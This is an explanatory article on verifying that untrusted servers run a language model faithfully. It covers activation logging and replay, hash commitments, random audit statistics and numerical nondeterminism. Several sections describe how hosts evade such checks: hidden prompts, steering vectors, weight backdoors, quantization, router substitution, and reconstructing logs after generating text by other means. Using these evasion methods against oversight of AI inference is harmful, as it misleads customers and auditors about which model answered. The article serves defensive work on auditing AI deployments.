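# Detecting tampering with an AI model's computation by logging its intermediate values

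## The untrusted host, the record it keeps and the trusted reference

Most people use large language models on servers that somebody else operates. The operator, or an intruder on the server, can swap the model for a cheaper one, add hidden instructions before the question or edit the answer, and the reply will usually still read well. One defence is to make the server record intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing each reply. A second party then repeats the computation on a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers. Researchers call this approach *verifiable inference*, where "inference" means running a trained model as opposed to training it. A stronger method has the server produce a cryptographic proof that it did the work correctly, but this takes far more computation.

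### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are billions of numbers learned in training that do not change between requests.

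The operations come in layers. The model first turns each input token into a long list of numbers. Each layer combines the lists it receives with its own weights, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes new lists to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. Unlike the weights, which are part of the model, activations are specific to one input, and a server normally discards them when it no longer needs them.

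After the last layer the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling procedure then picks one token. The usual rule gives token $i$, with logit $\ell_i$, the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first to 87%, and at temperature 0 the server simply takes the highest-scoring token every time. Operators often discard unlikely tokens before the draw, either by keeping only the *k* best (top-k) or by keeping the smallest group whose probabilities add up to some share such as 0.99 (top-p). The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator. Anyone who knows its starting number, the seed, can repeat the draw.

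The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. This phase, called decode, is slow because each token depends on the one before it. When the text already exists, the model can process all its positions in parallel, in a single pass called prefill, using the same mathematical operations. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking inference despite numerical noise, prefill throughput is often three to five times that of decode. Checking a reply therefore takes less computing time than generating it, because the checker already has the reply and can feed it in with the prompt to get the activations and logits for every position at once.

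### Three roles and three common cases

The host is the machine that runs the model, together with whoever operates it, and it is untrusted. The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the host ran the agreed computation. The host keeps a log of the model's intermediate values, either whole or compressed. To check the log, the verifier recomputes those values by running the reference, a trusted copy of the model and its settings, on the same input and output. This step is called replay. The log and the replay can differ even without tampering, because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to allow for some difference.

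"The model and its settings" needs a precise definition. In Karvonen and colleagues' scheme, the agreed specification covers the architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the temperature and other sampling settings, and the seed, so a host that serves the right weights at the wrong temperature violates it.

Different parties hold the reference in different cases. In the simplest case, a customer buys access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. A customer with enough hardware to run the model can download the weights and act as both verifier and holder of the reference. However, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that most users have to rely on outside providers for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, because of its size.

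A developer may also want to check servers that run its own model. Anthropic, for example, serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In this case the developer has the trusted reference and worries about faults, intruders and its own staff. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists insider threats and tampering during deployment among developers' reasons for wanting verifiable inference. It also records Anthropic's public commitment to build a prototype that signs model outputs in a way that ties them to a specific set of weights.

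The hardest case is when an outside auditor checks a developer. Evaluators may have tested a model for dangerous abilities before release, and their results apply only if the model now running is the one they tested. But the weights are a trade secret, so the auditor cannot keep a copy. Either a third machine that both sides trust has to hold the reference, or the developer has to prove properties of the weights without revealing them.

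### What a host can alter

*What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?* (Kind, 2025) represents a run of a model as $O = M_P(I)$, where the model $M$, with settings $P$, turns the input $I$ into the output $O$. A host can interfere with the model, the settings, the input or the output.

The crudest change to $M$ is to serve a smaller model under the name of a larger one. A host can more subtly keep the right model and edit some of its weights, perhaps to plant a backdoor, a hidden change that alters behaviour only on inputs containing a particular trigger. Hosts usually tamper to save money, most often through quantization, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter and slightly changes the results. The host can also interfere while the model runs, without changing the stored weights. For instance, it can add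 a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the activations of some layer, which pushes the model towards or away from a kind of behaviour.

Most changes to $I$ are hidden prompts. Operators routinely place instructions in front of the user's text, and the user cannot see whether these are the ones agreed on. Changes to $P$ affect the temperature, the top-p cut-off or the random draw.

The host, or anyone who relays $O$, can also rewrite it once the model has finished. API routers, for example, forward requests to several model providers through one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how these routers end the customer's encrypted connection and open a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read the whole exchange, and the customer cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Substitution is more harmful when the altered text is a command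 that a program will carry out on a computer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers already in operation that could manipulate such commands or steal secrets.

A log of activations can reveal different weights, lower precision or a hidden prompt, because these change the activations. Token selection and any later editing of the output happen after the last activation, so detecting them requires additional mechanisms.

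### Documented cases

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, run by nine companies. An endpoint is an address where customers can reach a particular model. They collected about ten completions per prompt from each endpoint, using prompts such as unfinished Wikipedia passages, and did the same with the weights Meta had published. Then they tested statistically whether the two sets of text could have come from the same distribution. An endpoint failed only if its text differed from that of both the full-precision model and the 16-bit version. Eleven of the 31 failed. Perplexity failed on every model it offered, and text from its Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is another company's model.

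Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together.ai, had mentioned quantization but passed every test. (Liang co-founded the company and declares the interest.) Perhaps the quantization did not apply to the tested endpoints, or perhaps the test was not sensitive enough to detect it. In simulations with about ten samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4%, so the test missed an altered model roughly one time in four.

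Later audits found similar discrepancies. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. In 10 of 34 cases where two providers offered the same model, the answers differed so much that they seemed to come from different models. Unofficial resellers appear to be worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three in depth. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

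Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found that 7 of the 10 cheap ones and 2 of the 10 others behaved differently from the official service. The sample was small and not random, and when they retested 35 pairs of relay and model, the verdict changed for seven. In their billing, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could not tell from outside whether those relays had put a great deal of hidden text in front of the customer's question or padded the count.

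None of this establishes bad intent. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much honest mistakes can affect a model's output. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot acknowledged that performance was inconsistent across providers and that customers had no easy way to check it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some providers reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics about when and how the model called outside tools. A later post, Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, traces a significant portion of the early complaints to wrong sampling settings, but still reports widespread gaps between third-party services and the official one.

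*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, traces the causes of such a gap. An engineer ran Kimi K2 on a standard benchmark and got 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The weights were fine, but the serving software had dropped a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. The software also garbled empty messages in the conversation history. Fixing the prompt format raised the count to around a thousand. The engineer also learned that Moonshot's service quietly renames certain identifiers in the history before the model reads them. A verifier's reference therefore has to include the code that prepares the input as well as the right weights.

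Developers can also miss errors on their own servers. In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite of the code that selects tokens. The rewrite exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for Google's TPU chips, and for some requests the most probable token was excluded from selection. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the rollbacks to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another. Whether the fault appeared depended on how many requests the chip was handling together and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Karvonen and colleagues also attribute stray Thai and Chinese characters in English replies to this bug, but Anthropic traces those to a separate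 misconfiguration in the same weeks. The weights were unchanged here too. Replaying the sampling step on a correct implementation would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, since a missing top token is a large departure from the reference.

Other changes are deliberate. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Newsday (2025) reported xAI's explanation that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. By xAI's account, then, an insider did the tampering, as in the developer's case, and did it through a hidden prompt.

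A year later the developer made the change as a matter of policy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card, a document of safety disclosures, announced a safeguard against requests for help in building competing frontier models. Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would limit the model's effectiveness through changed prompts, steering vectors or small sets of additional weights. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and Goldman (2026) reported the company's apology and its decision to make the safeguard visible in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the revision came on 11 June, and Anthropic's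 apps now send such requests to an older model and notify the user.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a company can hide a change made while the model runs far more easily than one made during training. The company can switch a runtime change on or off quickly and aim it at one political party or one person. The argument is sound, and the Fable case illustrates it. An outsider sampling ordinary requests at random would have needed more than 3,000, on average, to trigger the safeguard once, and would then have seen only a mediocre answer.

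Wu and colleagues concede that their comparison of a host's replies cannot identify which model ran, because changed instructions, settings or stored answers can shift the results in the same way as a different model. A log gives the verifier much more to compare because it records thousands of numbers for every token of a specific request.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

The host writes the log, even though it is the party under suspicion. If the verifier waits a week before asking for a few entries, a dishonest host could use that time to compute entries that look correct. Three standard cryptographic tools prevent this kind of rewriting.

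A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and any change to the data gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3.

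A commitment uses a hash function to fix data without revealing it. Suppose the host has logged the value 0.73. It picks a long random string $r$, hashes 0.73 and $r$ together and sends the hash to the verifier. The verifier learns nothing about the value from this hash, whereas without $r$ it could hash 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and so on until one matched. Later the host reveals 0.73 and $r$, and the verifier hashes them together and checks that the result matches the hash it received earlier. To claim that it had logged 0.74 instead, the host would need a different input with the same hash, which it cannot find.

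A Merkle tree lets the host commit to many entries with one short string and open any one of them without revealing the others. For four entries, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the host hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together to get $h_{ab}$ and the last two to get $h_{cd}$. It then hashes $h_{ab}$ with $h_{cd}$ to get the root, which it publishes. To open $c$, the host sends $c$, the hash of $d$, and $h_{ab}$. The verifier hashes $c$, combines the result with the hash of $d$ to get $h_{cd}$, combines that with $h_{ab}$, and checks that the result matches the published root. The more entries there are, the more this saves compared with sending them all. For about a million entries, the host sends the opened entry and 20 hashes, and the hashes total 640 bytes under SHA-256.

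These tools stop the host from changing its record after committing to it, but they don't ensure that the record is true, because the host can commit to invented numbers. The verifier also can't check the record by hashing the replayed activations and comparing the hashes, since a rounding difference in the last digit would change the whole hash. The host has to reveal the committed values so that the verifier can compare them with the replayed ones as numbers.

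### Faithful execution and a sound reference

Replay can show whether the host ran the reference faithfully, but it can't show whether the reference deserves trust. In the Fable case, the log and replay would have matched if the auditor's reference had included the silent safeguard. They also match if someone altered the weights before the verifier copied them. If those weights contain a backdoor, an honest host reproduces it in every run, and so does the replay.

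## Recording a run and repeating it on a trusted machine

Checking a computer by repeating its work is an older idea than language models. In the late 1990s, computer scientists studied mobile agents, programs that travel from one computer to another to do a job for their owner. A shopping agent might visit several florists' computers, compare prices, buy from the cheapest and return with the remaining money. Each florist's computer runs the agent's code and can tamper with it.

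*A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) describes two ways for a florist to win the sale dishonestly. The florist's computer can overwrite the variable that holds the name of the best shop. It can also run the unaltered program incorrectly, treating the test "is this price lower than the best so far?" as true whatever the price. Inspecting the code afterwards would not expose the second trick. Similarly, a hash of a language model's stored weights would not reveal a steering vector that the host adds while the model runs.

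### Vigna's traces

In *Protecting Mobile Agents through Tracing*, Vigna (1997) proposed that each host keep a record from which the agent's owner could repeat the agent's visit. The chapter *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (1998) describes the aim as detecting attacks on an agent's code, state and execution flow.

The record, or trace, can leave out most of what the program computes, because those values follow from the agent's state on arrival and the data it receives from outside. In Hohl's five-line example, the program reads a value *x*, sets *y* = *x* + *z*, sets *m* = *y* + 1, reads a second value *k* and adds *k* to *m*. The trace contains only the two values from outside, *x* = 5 and *k* = 2. If *z* was 3 when the agent arrived, anyone with the trace can work out that *y* is 8 and that *m* is first 9 and then 11.

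When the agent finishes on a host, the host hashes the trace and the agent's final state, signs both hashes and sends them to the next host with the agent. The first host keeps the trace. The next host sends back a signed message confirming the state it received, so it cannot later claim to have started from a different one. The owner checks the traces only if they suspect fraud after the agent returns. They ask the hosts for their traces, starting with the first host, and check that each trace matches its signed hash. The owner then reruns the agent from its state on arrival, using the recorded inputs, and compares a hash of the resulting state with the one the host signed.

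Vigna's original trace also listed every program statement that the host executed. Hohl argues that this list adds no security because a cheating host can also write down the correct list, so only comparing the final states exposes the cheating.

A host can evade detection by lying about its input. Suppose the host in the example wants *m* to end up as 20. If it only reports 20, the owner's replay gives 11 and exposes the fraud. But if it also writes *k* = 11 in the trace instead of *k* = 2, the replay gives 20 as well. Hohl (2000), in *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*, therefore says the method detects every attack that changes the final state, as long as the host does not lie about input. The paper suggests that whoever produces the input sign it, or that a trusted third party relay it. Hohl also notes that the owner learns which host cheated but not what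 it changed, because the owner has only a hash of the false state.

A 1999 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, lists other practical drawbacks. Hosts have to keep many large logs, and owners check them only occasionally, usually after a suspicious result. The method also did not support programs that do several things at once or software that optimises a program as it runs. *Certificates for Mobile Code Security* (Tan and Moreau, 2002) moved the checking to a trusted server, which verifies the traces for the platform that launched the agent and issues a certificate.

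### Hohl's reference states

Hohl defines an attack broadly as any difference between what a host does and what an honest "reference host" would do with the same state and resources. This includes honest mistakes. Nobody can observe everything a host does, so Hohl compares only the agent's departing state to the reference state, which an honest host would produce from the same starting state and input. A host may rewrite the agent's code to make it faster if the result is the same.

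Under Vigna's scheme, a corrupted agent continues to other hosts, and the owner may never suspect anything. The owner's computer could check each visit as it ends, but then it would be running the whole agent itself, and there would be no reason to send the agent to other hosts. Hohl instead has each host check the previous one.

Suppose the agent goes from its home computer to host 2 and then to host 3. The home computer signs the agent's starting state. Host 2 checks the signature, runs the agent and signs the new state. It then sends host 3 both states, both signatures and all the input the agent received on host 2. Host 3 reruns host 2's session from the starting state and the recorded input. If the result differs from the state host 2 signed, host 3 stops and sends everything to the owner, who can prove what host 2 changed. Otherwise, host 3 runs its own session and passes the corresponding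 material to host 4. If a host is known to be trustworthy, the next one can skip the check.

Hohl estimated that this roughly doubles the work in each session. In tests, total running time rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2. The low end understates the overhead of repeating a session, because only the middle one of the three hosts on the test route was untrusted. The protected agent therefore ran its main routine four times instead of three, which accounts for the factor of 1.3 for agents that spent nearly all their time computing.

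The protocol fails if two consecutive hosts collude, since the second can approve the first one's false state. Having *n* extra hosts repeat each session would expose a fraud by up to *n* colluding hosts, but would require correspondingly more computation. Each host also sees the previous host's input, which may be confidential.

Comparing states cannot detect some attacks. A host can copy the agent's electronic money and spend it, and the agent's state will look normal. It can also make the agent buy something and then send on a second copy that never made the purchase. Hohl concluded that checking more often, even after every statement, would not help, because a host can run one agent correctly to produce the evidence while it uses a manipulated one for real business. A host can use the same method to defeat logs of a language model's computation.

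### Remote audit

Repeating a long computation in full takes a lot of computing time, so *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit*, by Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin, looks for a way to repeat only a small part. A manager divides a large job among strangers' computers and pays for the work. In the paper's example, the job is to find a secret number by trying every possibility. Most workers will find nothing even if they do the search, so the manager cannot tell from a report of finding nothing whether a worker searched at all.

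Their software divides each job into steps and saves a snapshot of the program's state between them. The worker hashes every snapshot and submits the hashes. Only afterwards does the verifier choose a snapshot at random and ask for it. The verifier loads the snapshot, runs the program as far as the next one and compares a hash of the result with the hash that the worker submitted. Monrose and colleagues do not describe any signatures; the hashes already stop the worker from changing its record. If *L* of the *N* snapshots are wrong and the verifier checks *K*, the chance of finding a wrong one is at least

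$$1 - \left(\frac{N-L}{N}\right)^K$$

Checking random steps in every job can catch a cheating worker more reliably than repeating whole jobs. Suppose a worker receives 100 jobs of 100 steps each and does only 95% of the work. If the verifier checks one random step in every job, the worker's best plan is to skip five steps in each, and the verifier still has a 99.4% chance of catching it. If the verifier instead uses the same effort to repeat one complete job, the worker would do 95 jobs properly and skip the other five entirely, and the verifier would have a 5% chance of catching it.

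These figures assume that the worker cheats to save effort. Monrose and colleagues distinguish such workers from malicious ones, who will spend extra effort to spoil the result, and address only the first group. A malicious worker who corrupts a single step in one of the 100 jobs, and computes all later steps correctly from the wrong value, has about a 1% chance of being caught. The difference is just as important for language models, because a host that quantizes a model to save money alters every reply, whereas a host that wants to deceive one customer may alter very few.

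Monrose and colleagues list other limits. Programs that use outside input or random data need special handling by the programmer or the compiler. The steps should take similar amounts of time, or the verifier has to weight its choices. Each step must also produce a result that is hard to guess, because a worker could guess a yes-or-no result correctly half the time.

Keeping the snapshots also slowed the search. On one machine, the search took 277 seconds without monitoring, 458 seconds with a snapshot after each tenth of the work, and about 1,452 seconds with a snapshot at every step. Checking 10% of one worker's snapshots took 109 seconds, much more than a tenth of the original running time, partly because Java's debugging tools kept pausing and resuming the program.

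### Replaying a language model

In some ways a language model is easier to replay than a shopping agent. It performs a fixed sequence of operations without reading a clock or a database. Apart from the prompt, the only outside influence on a reply is the random draw that picks each token, and the reply records the result of every draw. The prompt and the reply can therefore serve the same purpose as Vigna's trace. A verifier can use them and the reference to recompute all the activations.

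While the host generates the reply, it copies the activations of one or more layers into the log. The verifier later replays the prompt and the reply in one prefill pass and compares the resulting activations with the log, position by position.

A single pass over the whole reply is enough because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, as *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking inference on a network of untrusted machines, explains. When the host chose the fiftieth token of a reply, it had the prompt and the first 49 tokens. The verifier has the whole reply, but the later tokens do not affect this calculation, so both compute the same thing.

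This takes less chip time than generating the reply because the chip reads the model's weights from memory fewer times. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for compressing activation logs, explains that the speed of decode depends mainly on how fast the chip can move data from its large memory to the small, fast memory beside its arithmetic units. At 16 bits each, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes. The host reads them about 500 times to generate a 500-token reply for a single customer, while the verifier reads them once to check it, applying them to all the positions together. In practice hosts generate replies for many customers at the same time, so one reading serves them all. This helps explain why the advantage Karvonen and colleagues report for prefill is usually only three- to fivefold.

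*VeriLLM* further reduces each verifier's work by dividing the model's layers into segments. Each verifier receives the activations that enter its segment and computes the ones that leave it, so it needs no other part of the model. With eight equal segments, each verifier does about an eighth of the work of a full prefill. The idea resembles the remote audit of the 1990s, but with groups of layers instead of program steps.

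Ong and colleagues log only the final layer's activations. Each layer's output feeds the next, so interference early in the model normally changes the final activations too. They consider whether a host could save money by leaving out layers, or by training a smaller model to imitate the final activations. They think this is unlikely, because a small model that could do this reliably would perform as well as the large one. They allow that it might work if the large model was poorly trained.

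An easier way to cheat is to generate the reply by some other means and produce the log afterwards. Suppose a host adds a hidden instruction to recommend a certain brand. After getting the reply, it removes the instruction and runs the customer's original prompt with that reply through the correct model. It logs the activations from this second run, which match the verifier's replay. The model might hardly ever give that reply to the original prompt, but comparing activations does not test how likely the tokens were. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore describes such methods as "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". They show that the model produces these activations when it processes this text, but not where the text came from.

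The trick can even save the host money. A host can generate the text with a small, cheap model and use the large one only for prefill, which is as cheap for the host as it is for the verifier. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method will not detect this. Detecting it requires a check on how the host selected the tokens.

A cryptographic proof does not automatically close this gap. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a scheme that divides a run into chunks and proves a sample of them. The scheme proves a standardised version of the computation with quantized weights, and the paper warns that such a proof "is not evidence that an earlier native floating-point execution took place". A customer's reply would normally come from that native execution, so the host has the same opportunity as Hohl's host with two agents.

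False input remains a problem only for some verifiers. A customer checking a reply to his own prompt already knows the input, but an outside auditor reviewing other people's conversations may have to get the prompts from the host, which could falsify them. When a model searches the web or reads files during a task, the host can also falsify what the model receives, for example by inventing a web page and recording it as genuine. Replay would not detect this, because it would reproduce the model's response to the invented page exactly. Hohl's remedy still applies, since the customer or the website can sign what it sends.

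### The size of a raw log

Ong and colleagues calculate that storing the final activations for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 terabytes for Llama 3.1 70B. The final layer of this model produces 8,192 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the arithmetic is:

$$8{,}192 \times 2 = 16{,}384 \text{ bytes per token}$$

$$16{,}384 \times 4{,}096 \approx 67 \text{ megabytes per query}$$

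$$67 \text{ megabytes} \times 100{,}000 \approx 6.7 \text{ terabytes}$$

A token of English text is about four characters long, so the log is roughly 4,000 times as large as the conversation. Logging the output of all 80 of the model's layers would bring the total to about 537 terabytes. A busy service handles 100,000 queries very quickly, so its operator would have to buy storage continually or delete logs before anyone had time to check them.

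Compression can shrink the log about a thousandfold, but it does not speed up replay. In tests with Llama 2 13B, Ong and colleagues measured the same validation time, 81 milliseconds, for raw and compressed activations. To reduce total replay time, the verifier has to check fewer runs.

### How many runs to check

Suppose a host alters a fraction *f* of its runs and the verifier picks *n* at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being an honest run, so the chance that all *n* are honest is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of catching at least one altered run is therefore

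$$P = 1 - (1-f)^n$$

This is Monrose and colleagues' formula, applied to whole runs instead of snapshots. If the host alters 1% of its runs and the verifier checks 300, then *P* = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of runs does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well for a service with a hundred million runs as for one with a hundred thousand. Checking 300 runs would also reduce the data the host has to send from the 6.7 terabytes above to about 20 gigabytes, although the host would have to keep the rest until the verifier had chosen which runs to check.

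Rare alterations are much harder to find:

| Share of runs altered | Chance of catching at least one with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 9% | 9,985 |

The last row uses the share of traffic that Anthropic expected the silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5 to affect. If a host targets one person who accounts for one run in a million, the verifier needs about three million checks. Random auditing is therefore poor at protecting an individual target, although it is good at exposing a host that cuts costs across its whole service. A targeted person is better off checking every reply they receive.

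The formula assumes that the verifier chooses runs at random after the host has committed to its logs. A host that knows in advance which runs the verifier will check can behave honestly in those and cheat in the others. For the same reason, the random choice must be unpredictable in practice. Monrose and colleagues acknowledged that workers could exploit the random number generators then available in Java, and recommended hardware generators.

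It also assumes that checking an altered run always exposes the alteration. If a check exposes it only with probability *d*, the verifier must replace *f* with *f* × *d*. For a subtle change that replay catches half the time, the 95% in the example falls to about 78%. A stricter comparison would raise *d*, but honest runs would fail more often. If one honest run in a thousand fails, a verifier who checks 300 runs from an honest host has about a 26% chance of accusing it of tampering.

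## Why honest runs differ and how the tolerance is set

Honest runs can fail a strict comparison because computers round after every addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit number format. The largest number FP16 can hold is 65,504, and near that size it can hold only multiples of 32. Suppose a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1. If it starts with the two large numbers, it gets 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If it starts with −65,504 and 1, the exact answer is −65,503, which FP16 cannot hold, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

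Language models often run in BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a much wider range but keeps only two or three significant digits. Most activations are sums of thousands of products. A chip can add these in many different orders, and rounding can make the totals differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shuffling and adding the same eight numbers ten thousand times produced 102 different totals.

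### What changes the order

GPUs, the chips that run most language models, divide long sums among many small processors. Kernels, the programs that carry out these operations, normally combine the partial sums in a fixed order. The order in which the processors finish is unpredictable, but it normally doesn't change the result, although people often blame it for differences between runs. When Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

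That order can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. When a batch is small, a kernel may split each sum into more pieces to keep all the processors busy. So a customer who sends the same question twice can get slightly different numbers if the server was busier the second time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, another program for serving models.

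*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) confirmed that runs match exactly if the GPU type, software, weights, batch size and how the model is split among GPUs all stay the same, even when the GPUs are rented from different cloud companies. The exceptions were certain kernels for models with integer-quantized weights. These kernels let processors add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

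Different types of GPU add numbers in different ways, and software cannot change the order of additions inside the chip. Badash and colleagues multiplied the lists (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) element by element and summed the products. An NVIDIA A100 gave the correct answer, 0.0020, but an NVIDIA L40S gave 0. Software updates can affect results as much as hardware does. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming software, activations in one model changed by 1 to 5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on an A100.

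Cankaya also ranked the sources of difference by size. Quantization and numerical precision caused the largest differences, followed by the method of computing attention (the step that mixes in information from earlier tokens) and the GPU type. Batch size and the difference between prefill and decode ranked lower. This helps a verifier because the most common way to cheat also causes the largest change. However, a replay may not match even on an identical machine, because the host generated the reply in decode and the verifier checks it in prefill.

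Honest runs of a mixture-of-experts model can also differ in which parts of the model process a token. Some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router scores them and sends each token to a few. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap one for the other, which changes the activations far more than rounding alone would. Karvonen and colleagues note that when experts have limited capacity, the choice of experts can also depend on which other requests are in the batch. Cankaya tested several mixture-of-experts models and never found that the content of neighbouring requests mattered, so this dependence may affect only some serving systems.

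### How rounding changes the text

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. In theory all the replies should have been the same, but there were 80 versions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The first 102 tokens were identical in all the replies. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, so the replies diverge further.

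Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models on four benchmarks, using three types of GPU. In BF16 at temperature 0, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of the problems in each benchmark. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that nondeterminism is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a different token early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

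A token changes when the rounding difference is larger than the gap between the two highest logits. Cooper and colleagues found that changing the GPU typically shifted this gap by 0.063 in BF16, and that the gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. A reply of several hundred tokens will therefore contain a few such near-ties. Cooper and colleagues also found that higher precision cannot eliminate changed tokens, although for small gaps, making the rounding ten times finer makes them ten times rarer.

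The experiment nearly went wrong because Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so runs on either side of midnight received different input. In tests that spanned two days, this alone caused apparent differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems. A verifier who replays a log therefore has to use the date of the original run.

Replay avoids this drift because the verifier feeds in the host's reply instead of generating its own. If both use the same model, their activations therefore normally differ only by the rounding at each position.

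### Removing the noise

If replay matched to the last bit, the verifier could compare hashes and accept no difference. Thinking Machines achieved bit-for-bit matches on fixed hardware with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the kernels use one configuration for all batch sizes. For attention, they split the earlier tokens into pieces of fixed length, whereas ordinary kernels vary the length with the load. The order for a given token must also be the same in prefill and decode, as replay requires. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

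The matrix multiplications ran about 20% slower. To generate 1,000 short replies, the standard software took 26 seconds, while the deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed, and later versions may have less overhead. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding in its V4 models as negligible. These kernels still require the host and the verifier to have the same type of GPU and the same software.

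*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives the same job to several providers. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and repeats only that one. This works only if honest providers always agree exactly, even on different GPUs, so the paper introduces RepOps, a library of operations that fixes the order of every sum. When a GPU multiplies matrices with RepOps, it can compute the entries of the result in parallel, but it has to add up the products for each entry one after another.

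How much RepOps slows inference depends heavily on the hardware. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, inference took 58% longer than with standard software on an A100 and 218% longer on the older, smaller T4. For Llama 8B, it took 98% longer on an A100 with more memory. These figures understate the slowdown for most hosts, because Arun and colleagues ran both versions in 32-bit precision. RepOps supports only that precision, so a host that normally uses 16 bits would also lose the savings from the smaller format. RepOps also works only when the model fits on one GPU, which rules out the largest models.

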